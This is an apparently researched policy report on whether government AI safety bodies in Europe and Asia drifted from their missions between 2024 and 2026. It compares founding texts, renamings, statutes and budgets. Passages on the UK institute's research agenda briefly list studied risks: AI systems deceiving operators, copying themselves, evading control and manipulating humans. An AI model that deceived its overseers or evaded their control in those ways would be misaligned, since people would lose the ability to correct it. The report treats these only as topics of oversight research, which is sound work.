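# Indicators of Mission Drift in Government AI Safety Bodies in Europe and Asia, 2024 to 2026

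## What would count as mission drift in a government AI safety body?

An AI safety body is a public body whose task is to evaluate advanced AI, research its risks or enforce safety rules on it. Britain opened the first on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit at Bletchley Park. By the autumn of 2026 the EU, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India had each founded or announced one. Many are called AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), but governments have used that name for a research group inside a ministry, a standing arrangement among existing agencies and a university centre that already had another name. The EU's counterpart, the AI Office, helps to enforce a law.

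Critics say that some government AI safety bodies have moved away from protecting the public and toward national security or the competitiveness of domestic industry. Governments often answer that only the wording has changed. Much of the argument began in Britain, where the AI Safety Institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the ministry responsible said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Both sides interpret the announcement as supporting their view. Deciding between them requires knowing beforehand which facts would count as drift and what to compare them with.

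### The bodies

| Body | Founded | Host | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | 2 November 2023 | Cabinet Office (until July 2026, the science and technology ministry, DSIT) | Evaluator and research funder |
| AI Office (EU) | Decision of 24 January 2024, in force 21 February 2024 | European Commission, digital directorate (DG CONNECT) | Regulator, with evaluation and promotion tasks |
| Japan AISI | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Coordinator; develops evaluation methods |
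| Singapore AISI | 22 May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Evaluator and research coordinator |
| Korea AISI | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Evaluator |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Announced 30 January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Coordinator and research funder |
| INESIA (France) | 31 January 2025 | No legal entity of its own; two state directorates lead it | Coordinator of existing evaluators |
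| DE-AISI (Germany) | Decided 8 June 2026, announced 31 August 2026 | Start-up team at the cybersecurity office (BSI) and the network regulator (BNetzA) | Evaluator, still under construction |

Some of these dates depend on which event is treated as the start. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Britain's prime minister had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. The institute was established a week later with DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which sets out its functions. In India, the minister announced on 30 January 2025 that the country "is establishing" an institute, in the words of the Press Information Bureau (2025), so that date marks a promise more than an opening. For Germany, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, date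 the National Security Council's decision to June and the formal announcement to the end of August, with a small team already at work in between.

Only the AI Office is a regulator. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), it investigates possible infringements of the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. It then helps the Commission prepare its decisions. DSIT wrote that the UK institute "is not a regulator" and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release models.

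A body's type affows how it can drift. A regulator can abandon its mission by leaving its powers unused, even if its written mission and staff stay the same. An evaluator without powers depends on developers to let it test their models. A coordinator may have almost nothing of its own to lose. Fabien Le Voyer of the French research institute Inria explained in the institute's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA creates no new entity. LNE (2025), the national metrology laboratory, lists the members as itself, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the digital-regulation centre PEReN. Checking INESIA for drift therefore means examining what those four do.

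### Three forms of drift

Mission drift is a lasting change in what a body does or whom it serves, away from its founding remit. The remit is the set of tasks, risks and powers that a law, decision or official statement gives the body. Dropping one line of testing for a quarter to deal with an urgent model release would not count as drift. A change that lasts through a budget round and the arrival of a new minister is much more likely to count.

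Drift can take three forms:

- Narrowing, in which some risks leave the work while others stay. An institute that used to test models for discrimination and for help with bioweapons goes on testing only for the second.
- Redirection, in which the purpose changes. An institute that a government founded to warn the public about dangerous models now spends its time helping domestic firms to sell theirs abroad.
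- Capacity loss, in which the remit stays the same but money, staff, powers or access no longer suffice for it. An office keeps its duty to evaluate the largest models after most of its evaluators have left.

A body can lose only capacity it once had. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the Korean institute was short of staff when it launched, and linked the shortage to its status as an affiliate of ETRI. A body that starts short of staff and stays that way can fairly be criticized for its weak foundation, but it has not drifted. A new task is not drift by itself either. If headcount stays fixed, however, the new task takes people from old ones, so adding it can narrow the body's work in practice.

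### Reform, adaptation and new wording

When a legislature openly rewrites a body's mandate, the change is reform rather than drift. South Korea is a nearly pure example. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which provides for an AI safety institute, in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The institute had already opened in November 2024, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Work that the institute takes up because the act requires it belongs to a new mandate, set on a known date by known legislators. People who object to that mandate can raise it with the legislators who voted for it. The act therefore provides a second baseline for measuring drift.

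Decisions by the executive fall somewhere in between. In July 2026 Britain's prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* openly announced the move and, in the same passage, a new taskforce at the centre of government to unlock AI's opportunities for growth. After the move the institute still described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The move changes who directs the institute, but whether it changes the mission depends on what the institute is told to do.

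Adaptation is harder to tell from drift, because a good safety body should change its work when the technology changes. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the UK institute would adjust its activities within its headline mission, and that its evaluation priorities were likely to expand. The AI Security Institute now reports that recent open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A body meant to minimise surprise has a decent reason to do more cyber testing when attackers can get strong models sooner. It helps to check whether the evidence of the new risk came before the change in the work, and whether the older work continued or ended for a reason the body gave.

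The British renaming shows that the label for a risk can change while the risk stays the same. In 2023 DSIT defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security had a much narrower meaning, the protection of AI systems themselves from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them. By those definitions, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem, and the founding paper listed it among the institute's evaluation priorities. In 2025 DSIT described the same danger as a security risk. The new vocabulary therefore explains part of the apparent change, but not the loss of any risks that were dropped, which can be found only by comparing the remit texts and the work.

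### Why public bodies leave their mandates

Political scientists and sociologists studied mission drift long before AI institutes existed, mostly in American agencies, schools and welfare programmes. Four of their ideas are relevant here, and an observer would look for drift in different places depending on which one they used.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast treated drift as a problem of delegation in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Legislators strike a bargain and hand it to an agency whose officials have their own preferences. Bureaucratic drift occurs when the agency produces something other than what the legislators agreed. Often the legislators can't correct it. Suppose policy runs from 0 (strict) to 10 (lenient), one chamber wants 2, the other wants 8, and they settle on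 5. If the agency then sets policy at 7, the first chamber objects, but the second prefers 7 to 5 and blocks any correction. In this simplified version of their model, the agency can set policy anywhere between 2 and 8 without being overruled, because both chambers gain from a correction only if policy falls below 2 or rises above 8.

The three argued that because correction after the fact is so unreliable, legislators impose duties to consult, give notice and explain from the start, so that affected groups can raise the alarm early. The decision that created the AI Office includes provisions of this sort. The office must regularly consult scientists, civil society and citizens, and its monitoring of unforeseen risks includes responding to alerts from a scientific panel. If bureaucratic drift were under way, officials would be changing how the office acts while its legal text stayed the same.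 Some members of the founding coalition would complain, others would keep quiet, and no correcting law would pass. There is little room for this kind of drift at the UK institute, because it rests on a policy paper rather than an act of parliament, and a minister who dislikes what it does can change its instructions without a vote.

That same freedom exposes it to the danger that Kenneth Shepsle described in *Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency* (1992). The coalition that creates an agency cannot bind the coalition that later oversees it, and the new coalition may redirect the agency through money, appointments and supervision without changing the law. Shepsle also saw a trade-off. Insulating an agency protects the original bargain from later politicians but gives the agency more freedom to depart from that bargain on its own, while tight political control has the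 opposite effect. Coalitional drift should be visible in its timing, with ministers starting changes after elections and reshuffles. Budgets and instructions would change before the work does, and staff who had joined for the old mission might leave.

Britain's founding paper now carries a banner marking it as a publication of the 2022 to 2024 Sunak government, which a Labour government replaced in July 2024. The AI Office has more protection because legislation fixes its enforcement tasks. But it is part of a Commission directorate and follows that directorate's annual management plan, so a new Commission could steer it without changing the law.

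James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) examines how institutions change without any visible break. In layering, reformers add new rules beside the old ones, typically because defenders of the old rules are strong enough to prevent repeal. An observer finds amended texts, new units and longer task lists, and has to check whether the older tasks still get staff. In conversion, the rules stay the same, but people use them for a new purpose, which requires rules loose enough to allow it. The change appears only in how officials interpret the rules and spend their time. The team on criminal misuse that the UK institute set up with the Home Office in 2025 looks like layering. If the AI Office shifted its staff from investigating models to supporting start-ups, that would be conversion, since its founding decision provides for both.

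Mahoney and Thelen also use the word "drift", but more narrowly than this report does. For them it means that rules stay the same while circumstances change, so the rules have a different effect. One kind of capacity loss resembles this. An institute with a flat budget and a fixed number of testers can fall behind its remit without anyone deciding that it should, because developers release more models, and more capable ones, each year.

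John Meyer and Brian Rowan raised a doubt about the texts themselves in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the formal structures that others around them consider proper, because these bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. They used the term decoupling for how organisations keep working by letting their practice differ from their formal structure. Such organisations also avoid close inspection of their results. An observer would then expect names and organisation charts to change when outsiders are watching, goals to be too vague for anyone to fail, and daily work to change little.

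The French government announced INESIA at the start of the week of events around the Paris AI summit, and one stated aim, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), was to let France play a full role in the international network of such institutes. Pralle and colleagues point out that Germany's decision carries out a commitment from the 2024 Seoul summit. These facts give some reason to keep decoupling in mind, though neither proves that the institute concerned is for show. Decoupling means that a body's name and remit can mislead in an argument about drift, since the body may keep doing the same work after being renamed, or stop doing it while its remit stays the same.

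### Choosing a baseline

Identifying mission drift means comparing two points in time, and the result often depends on the earlier one, the baseline. The baseline may be a dated document or a level of activity. Governments launch these bodies with several documents that do not match one another.

*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's press release on the day the institute opened, said the new body would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper, published the same day, is more carefully worded. It gives the mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" and lists four areas that early evaluations "will likely cover": misuse by malicious actors, societal impacts (including biased outputs and effects on democracy),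 the strength of safeguards, and loss of control (the risk that AI systems act outside human oversight and cannot be corrected).

If the institute stopped testing models for bias, it would break a promise in the press release, which would plainly count as narrowing. The list of four areas would also support a finding of narrowing, but a weaker one, because DSIT described them as early priorities and hedged them with "likely". There would be no drift from the mission statement, because bias in a chatbot is hardly a surprise from an unexpected advance. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the institute's work and still disagree about drift because one had read the press release and the other the mission statement.

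Promoting industry is part of the EU AI Office's original legal remit, so it is not in itself mission drift. The founding decision of January 2024 gave the office the task of supporting AI systems "that contribute to the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union", along with promoting innovation ecosystems. Its operating money comes from an EU programme for digital development. Because most people know the office as the enforcer of the EU AI Act, its work with start-ups can look like a redirection toward industry. A change in proportion could still count as drift, with promotion growing while investigations shrink. The decision gives no proportions, so the baseline for judging such a change has to be a level of activity.

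Several of the Asian institutes had economic aims from the beginning too. Korea AISI says that it evaluates the risks of AI models and that it is "empowering Korean AI companies to enhance their competitiveness". The purpose clause of the Korean act, in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), likewise covers national competitiveness as well as human rights and dignity. In May 2024, Singapore's government gave the existing Digital Trust Centre a second role as the country's institute. The centre had been running since October 2022 on a $50 million grant, with the aims of enabling industry to digitalise and making Singapore a trusted hub in the digital economy. Someone who looked at Singapore's record only from 2024 onward could mistake those aims for later additions.

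Japan presents the same problem with security. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the economy ministry's English announcement, lists the defence ministry and the police among the institute's partners. The Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), a Japanese paper from the same month, adds the National Security Secretariat and the government's cybersecurity centre, which the English announcement includes only under the general heading of the Cabinet Secretariat. The involvement of security officials in 2026 is therefore not a sign of change. The institute's remit is also unusually flexible. Both documents describe its tasks as provisional, and its deputy director, Hiramoto (平本, 2024), in *AIと規制について*, told a seminar that it would set its scope flexibly as developments at home and abroad required. It is difficult for a body to drift from such a remit, and also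 difficult to show that it has kept to it.

The German institute is too new to judge for mission drift. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to the cybersecurity challenges of advanced models. The current team covers both security and safety, and the digital ministry has announced a second phase with a broader range of subjects, so broadening would follow the plan. If the institute never gets beyond cybersecurity, the government will have failed to deliver what it announced rather than abandoned work already under way. India's announcement promised a "techno-legal approach" and tools for researchers and developers, and IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described a hub that hands projects to universities and companies. Neither lists the risks to be covered, which makes it hard to tell whether any are later dropped.

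Changes in a body's purposes or the risks it covers are best measured against the most formal text in force when it began, which is the Commission decision for the AI Office and the DSIT paper for the UK institute. Changes in capacity are best measured against the staff, money and access the body had in its first full year of work. Launch speeches are a poor measure of a mandate, but they record what a government promised, and a broken promise should be reported as such.

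### Six indicators

An indicator is an observable fact that is more likely if the mission has changed than if it has not. A new name is a weak one, because a government might choose it in either case. A cancelled research programme that the founding text had listed is stronger. Six kinds of evidence can supply such facts:

- Remit documents: which tasks, risks and powers the founding texts contain, and what later versions add, delete or redefine.
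- Budgets: how much money a body receives, for how long, and for which of its tasks.
- Hiring and leadership: what expertise a body recruits, where its leaders come from, and how many posts stay empty.
- Publications: which risks its evaluations and research cover, and which ones disappear from them.
- Ministerial direction: what ministers ask of the body in speeches, letters and formal instructions.
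- Enforcement and access: whether a regulator uses its powers, and whether a body without powers still gets to test models, especially before their release.

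## What do founding documents and their revisions show?

Remit documents are the easiest of the six indicators to check because governments publish and date them, but it is also easy to read too much into them. An institute's staff can rewrite its web page in an afternoon, whereas amending an EU regulation requires a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of the member states' governments. It helps to rank the texts by how hard they are to change before comparing their wording.

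| Kind of text | Who can change it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A legislature | EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment; Korea's AI Basic Act; Japan's AI law of 2025 |
| Formal decision | The authority that took it | Commission decision of January 2024; German National Security Council decision of June 2026 |
| Cabinet plan or policy paper | The government of the day | Japan's Basic Plan; Britain's founding paper of 2023 |
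| Ministerial statement, letter or press release | A minister | Britain's renaming announcement; Germany's announcement of August 2026 |
| Web page | The body's own staff | Mission lines and lists of research areas |

A statute binds everyone it addresses, and a formal decision binds the officials who work under the authority that took it. Texts in the lower three rows create no legal duties, although a minister's instruction to civil servants still works as an order while that minister stays in post. This matters in Britain, where the institute's whole remit is set out in texts from those rows.

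A rewritten statute is the best proof that a mandate has changed, but legislators rewrite statutes openly, so the change counts as reform rather than drift. Drift is more likely to appear first in press releases and web pages, but governments also reword those for presentation. Remit documents can therefore rarely prove drift by themselves, though they show what a government promised and when it withdrew the promise.

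Two versions of a remit can differ in the risks they cover, the verbs they use for the body's work (investigate, assist, promote), the people meant to benefit, and the body's powers. Britain's founding paper runs to several thousand words and the press release on the renaming to roughly one thousand, so the press release had to omit most of the older text. A topic's absence from a short document is therefore weak evidence of a changed remit, much weaker than an explicit exclusion.

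### Britain's renaming, line by line

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives the details. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to Parliament, headed "AI Security Institute", and wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). The table compares these texts with the founding paper. "Absent" means only that the text does not mention the subject as part of the institute's work.

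| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Statement and letter, 24 February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse images | Absent | Priority, with a new team | Priority |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Excluded | Excluded; other DSIT programmes take it on |
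| Freedom of speech | Absent | Excluded | Excluded |
| Privacy, psychological harm, effects on democracy | Priority | Absent | Absent |
| Strength of safeguards | Priority | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Priority | Absent | Present |
| Defence and security partners | "Defence and national security community" | Defence laboratory Dstl, cyber security centre, AI security laboratory | The same three |
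| Beneficiaries | "The UK and humanity" | Citizens of Britain and its allies | Britain; results go to allies |
| Powers over companies | None | None | None |

Bias is the only subject that the government put into the remit and later expressly removed. In the 2023 founding paper, DSIT listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms that evaluations would investigate, and it proposed tools for finding bias in training data. It also promised to build on the work of outside groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. In its 2025 press release, the government narrowed this stated remit, writing that the AI Security Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

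The government ruled out work on freedom of speech, but the 2023 founding paper had never assigned the institute any. The closest subjects in that paper are large-scale disinformation and effects on democracy. The three texts of February 2025 exclude neither, though they don't mention disinformation. The think tank ITIF (2025) nonetheless described the main news as the end of any commitment to consider "reducing bias or disinformation".

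When the government removed bias from the institute's remit, it added fraud and child sexual abuse images. The new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, was to research both and explore ways of stopping abusers from making such images with AI. DSIT's founding paper had mentioned cyber-criminality but neither of these crimes. They fit poorly with a mission of avoiding surprise from unexpected advances, since both are existing crimes that AI makes easier. Fraud, like discrimination, is also a common harm to individuals, which weakens ITIF's argument that little had changed because the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks.

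The risks in the press release all involve a person with bad intentions. Bias falls outside the list because a biased model can treat people unfairly without anyone wanting it to. By the same logic, loss of control should have been dropped too, since a system can escape human oversight without the involvement of a criminal or hostile state, and the press release does not mention it. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, drew the natural conclusion that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at AI running out of control.

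That conclusion proved wrong ten days later. The government had left loss of control out of an announcement but kept it in the remit. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He added that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks. His letter to Onwurah contains nearly the same warning.

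### The defence laboratory

The press release names the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research organisation, as a partner in assessing the risks of frontier AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, took this as a sign that the government was turning toward using frontier AI in defence and national security. She worried mainly that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear unready systems for use. She wanted safety-critical evaluation to be independent and insulated from industry partnerships. Unlike most critics of the renaming, she did not object to the loss of bias work.

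The texts give her prediction limited support. In his letter, Kyle said the institute's scientists were already collaborating with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning scientific abilities that people could use for weapons as well as for research. This work concerns what a model could help an attacker do. Neither Kyle nor the press release assigned the institute to assess whether an army can rely on a model. The founding paper had also already promised to use the expertise of the defence and national security community.

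DSIT wrote in the institute's 2023 founding paper that evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe". The government did not repeat this statement in the three texts of February 2025, nor did it withdraw it. If the institute began to certify models for military use, it would depart from a position that nobody has openly revised.

Khlaaf's concern about industry partnerships relates to the other half of the announcement, an agreement between Britain and the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. The press release presented this commercial partnership alongside safety testing, but the government attributed the partnership to its Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from the institute.

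### "The work won't change"

Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. The UK government's online register of public bodies fits their account. On 14 February, the government closed the old institute's entry with the status "changed name" and listed the renamed body as its successor.

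The institute's work can stay the same without a focus on bias if it had never done much about bias. Kyle took that line in Parliament, where he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In the letter he argued somewhat differently, saying the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". This suggests that the institute had not already been doing what the public expected, which is hard to square with his statement in Parliament.

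Other evidence suggests that the institute had a broader focus before it was renamed. Meyer noted that it had invited grant applications on the manipulation of public opinion and on bias in AI for transport and emergency services. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* described a remit that still covered wider societal impacts when the news broke. A later legal commentary, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), reports that the institute tested for manipulation and effects on society as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks. The government's "always" was therefore too strong for the remit, and probably for the work as well, though none of this evidence shows that bias was ever a large share of the work.

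In February 2025 the government withdrew its commitment to bias testing. This changed the institute's work if it had been doing a substantial amount of such testing. If it had done very little, the government had already failed to deliver a stated priority. Only the institute's publications can show how much activity ended with the commitment.

In a statement answering critics, Kyle said his department handled bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. He described the Challenge as support for developing solutions to bias and discrimination, and the assurance work as a way to ensure the economy adopts AI responsibly. Neither description includes testing the most advanced models for discrimination, as envisaged in the founding paper. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told Meyer that it was unclear whether a plan remained to address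 these harms "if not in AISI". Kyle's statement came ten days later and did not name anyone to take over the tests.

### Web pages and later British texts

The institute also changed its website. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* cited Politico's finding that several of the new phrases matched themes in a speech US Vice President J.D. Vance had given at the Paris summit days earlier. Tech Brew did not quote the edits, and similar wording cannot show why the staff made them.

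One publicly verifiable change is in the mission statement. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* gave the aim of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity". The AI Security Institute now aims to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and adds that it develops and tests mitigations. The new statement refers to governments instead of humanity, but the practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because the 2023 plan already included informing British and international policy and researching mitigations.

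A change in who receives the results may matter more than a change in research topics, because an institute could keep every topic and still serve fewer people if it stopped publishing. In 2023 DSIT promised that the institute would make its work "available to the world", and it included the public among the recipients. In February 2025 Kyle told Parliament that the government would share the research with "our allies". He did not say that publication would end, but his wording is a reason to watch for that.

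The lists of research areas are more informative than the mission line because they can be compared with the four priorities of 2023. UKAuthority reported that the research agenda the institute published after the renaming included cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The agenda also put more weight on technical solutions, including better safeguards and methods for keeping AI systems under control. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* introduced these topics with references to "serious security risks" and the government's plans for economic growth.

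This revision barely changed the coverage of loss of control. In 2023 DSIT asked whether AI systems could deceive their operators, copy themselves, adapt to human attempts to intervene, and help to build more powerful systems. The AI Security Institute now asks, under the heading of autonomy, whether they can manipulate humans, copy themselves, evade attempts to control them, and conduct their own AI research. It has separate headings for alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control, and safeguards, so the absence of safeguards from the announcement was also not evidence that the institute had dropped them.

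Of the four original priorities, only societal impacts has narrowed, and only in part. The current list still covers manipulation and persuasion, under "human influence". It also includes "societal resilience", which covers how to make society more robust as critical sectors adopt AI, and so concerns coping with the technology after it arrives. Discrimination and privacy were explicit in 2023 but have no heading in the current list.

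When DSIT founded the institute in 2023, it divided the work of the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. The institute took the safety research, while the department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities. In July 2026, the UK government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and public-sector adoption. The fact sheet on the move does not merge these tasks or give the institute a new duty to promote AI.

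In October, the institute took on emergency planning, which goes beyond its evaluation and research work of 2023. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The press release also names loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals. Ministers said they would explore covering this risk through a cyber security bill then before Parliament, but they did not promise the institute a statutory role in it.

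None of the British changes since 2023 is legally binding, so a later minister could restore bias testing as easily as Kyle ruled it out.

### The EU: binding changes that enlarged the AI Office

The EU's texts rank much higher. In January 2024, a European Commission decision gave the AI Office fifteen tasks connected with the coming AI Act and four "additional tasks", including support for competitiveness. Many of the verbs describing the office's role are modest (assist, contribute, support, encourage), and the Commission itself takes the formal decisions. The Commission also noted that it might revise the decision once the act had passed.

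The act came into force on 1 August 2024 and gave part of this remit a statutory basis. Article 64, as reproduced by SpringLex, requires member states to facilitate the tasks the act assigns to the office. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust this work to the office. Article 75 also allowed the office to supervise an AI system built on such a model if the same company had developed both.

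The task of supporting competitiveness stayed in the Commission's decision, so the Commission could delete or expand that task on its own. It could not end the office's duty to enforce the rules on general-purpose models unless Parliament and the member states changed the law, so the office's safety work has stronger protection on paper.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act with the stated aim of simplifying it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation postpones the duties on high-risk AI systems and reduces paperwork for smaller companies. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In the opening recitals, the legislators attributed the heavy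 burden on companies to late technical standards and slow preparation in the member states, and maintained that the level of protection would not fall.

Someone who sees the postponement as a retreat from safety has a reasonable argument about the law. It does not follow that the AI Office has retreated, because the same regulation enlarged the office's remit. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* sets out the main changes:

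- The office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both.
- Its authority extends to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, or that are such services themselves.
- It can inspect premises, accept binding commitments from companies, and impose fines and periodic penalty payments.
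- It may set up an EU-level regulatory sandbox, where developers test systems under supervision, with priority for smaller companies.

The office's exclusive competence does not cover AI systems under the EU's product-safety laws, certain high-risk systems, or systems used in law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the courts. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that national authorities supervise these systems. Where the office is in charge, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents directly to it, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados.

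These verbs are far stronger than those of January 2024. The office used to help prepare decisions, and now it can impose fines itself. Its supportive role has also grown, because it may now run a sandbox, whereas under the 2024 decision it contributed advice and tools to sandboxes that others ran. Companies get help with compliance from the same office that may later inspect them, and both activities need staff.

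These changes are binding and legislators made them openly, so they are reform rather than drift. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* records that the new powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The larger remit in force from that date is a second baseline for judging whether the office later neglects these tasks. Whether it uses the powers has to be judged from the evidence on enforcement.

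### Korea and Japan: two different uses of a statute

Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, as passed by the National Assembly in December 2024, allows the science minister to run a safety institute that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and maintains trust in a society that uses AI. Its tasks include defining and analysing risks, researching policy and evaluation methods, working on standards, and cooperating internationally. It also supports the safety duties the act places on developers of the most powerful systems.

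Competitiveness is absent from that list, although it appears in the purpose clause of the whole act and in the institute's description of itself. A reader of the web page alone would miss this tension between the Korean texts. Article 12 clearly covers helping companies test their models, but it would have to be read broadly to cover helping them win customers. The article says the minister "may" operate an institute but does not require it.

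Japan's 2025 AI law does not mention the country's AI safety institute. The law requires the government to draw up a Basic Plan for AI, which the cabinet first adopted in December 2025 and revised in 2026. The first plan called for strengthening the institute's capacity but did not change its purpose. A cabinet plan carries more political weight than the notice ministries used to launch the institute in February 2024, but the cabinet can rewrite the plan without parliament's approval. The institute's tasks therefore still rest on administrative texts, as they did when the government called them provisional.

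### Germany: a narrow decision and a broad announcement

The German National Security Council's decision of 8 June 2026 on the country's institute seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, while the announcement of 31 August is broader. Pralle and colleagues report that the announcement asks the institute to evaluate the opportunities of advanced models as well as their risks. It also promises more subjects in a second phase. The institute is also meant to strengthen German resilience and pass security-relevant findings to business and civil society.

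The decision ranks above the announcement, so the broader remit rests on the weaker text. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments had described such institutes in terms of safety research, testing and guidance, and had not mentioned economic promise. But Germany's plans included "opportunities" from the outset, so a future report from the institute on what AI could do for German industry would not be evidence of redirection.

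The texts agree that the institute is to have no powers over companies, and that the AI Office and national authorities will keep enforcing EU law. Much else is undecided, including the institute's legal form. Under outside proposals, it would examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as loss of control, and would be closely tied to the national security apparatus. So far these are only suggestions to the government.

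### France, Singapore and India

The other three governments, those of France, Singapore and India, have given their institutes little formal text to revise, and none of the founding announcements created a binding list of risks. In France, INESIA's priorities could shift through a change to its members' joint work programme, without any change in law. In Singapore, the balance between the university centre's two roles depends on administrative choices. Observers therefore have to look for drift in what the three institutes fund and publish.

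## What do budgets show?

Budgets are the most direct evidence of capacity loss. They could also show narrowing, but only if the government publishes what the money is for, and the British government mostly publishes only the total.

There are five things to check in a budget:

- Level: how much the body receives each year, after allowing for inflation. A lasting fall points to capacity loss.
- Share: what fraction of the government's AI spending goes to the body. This is evidence about the government's priorities and only indirectly about the body's mission, because an institute can lose share every year and still do all its old work.
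- Split: how the body divides its money among risks. If an institute moved half its testing money from societal harms to cyber attacks, that would be narrowing even in a year when its total grew.
- Duration: whether the money recurs. A one-off sum can pay for computers or a contract, but a manager who hires permanent evaluators with it will have to find their salaries elsewhere once it runs out.
- Spending: how much of an announced sum the body actually spends. Ministers announce ceilings and plans, and sometimes the same money twice.

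### Why the institute is hard to find in the accounts

Parliament votes money to departments rather than to teams inside them. The National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) places the UK institute inside DSIT's AI group, under a director general who was also responsible for "AI opportunities". The chart of 2025-26 spending in DSIT's annual report (2026) has no entry for the institute, although DSIT had planned £66 million for it. The chart does list UK Shared Business Services at £10 million and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, at £11 million, because both are separate bodies.

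Departments ask Parliament for money in documents called Estimates, which divide spending into broad lines. In a memorandum on its revised request for 2025-26, DSIT (2026) explained that each budget must go under a single line even when it serves several purposes. It put AI in a line called "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. The department also counts research as capital spending, so someone who checked only day-to-day running costs would probably miss most of the institute's budget.

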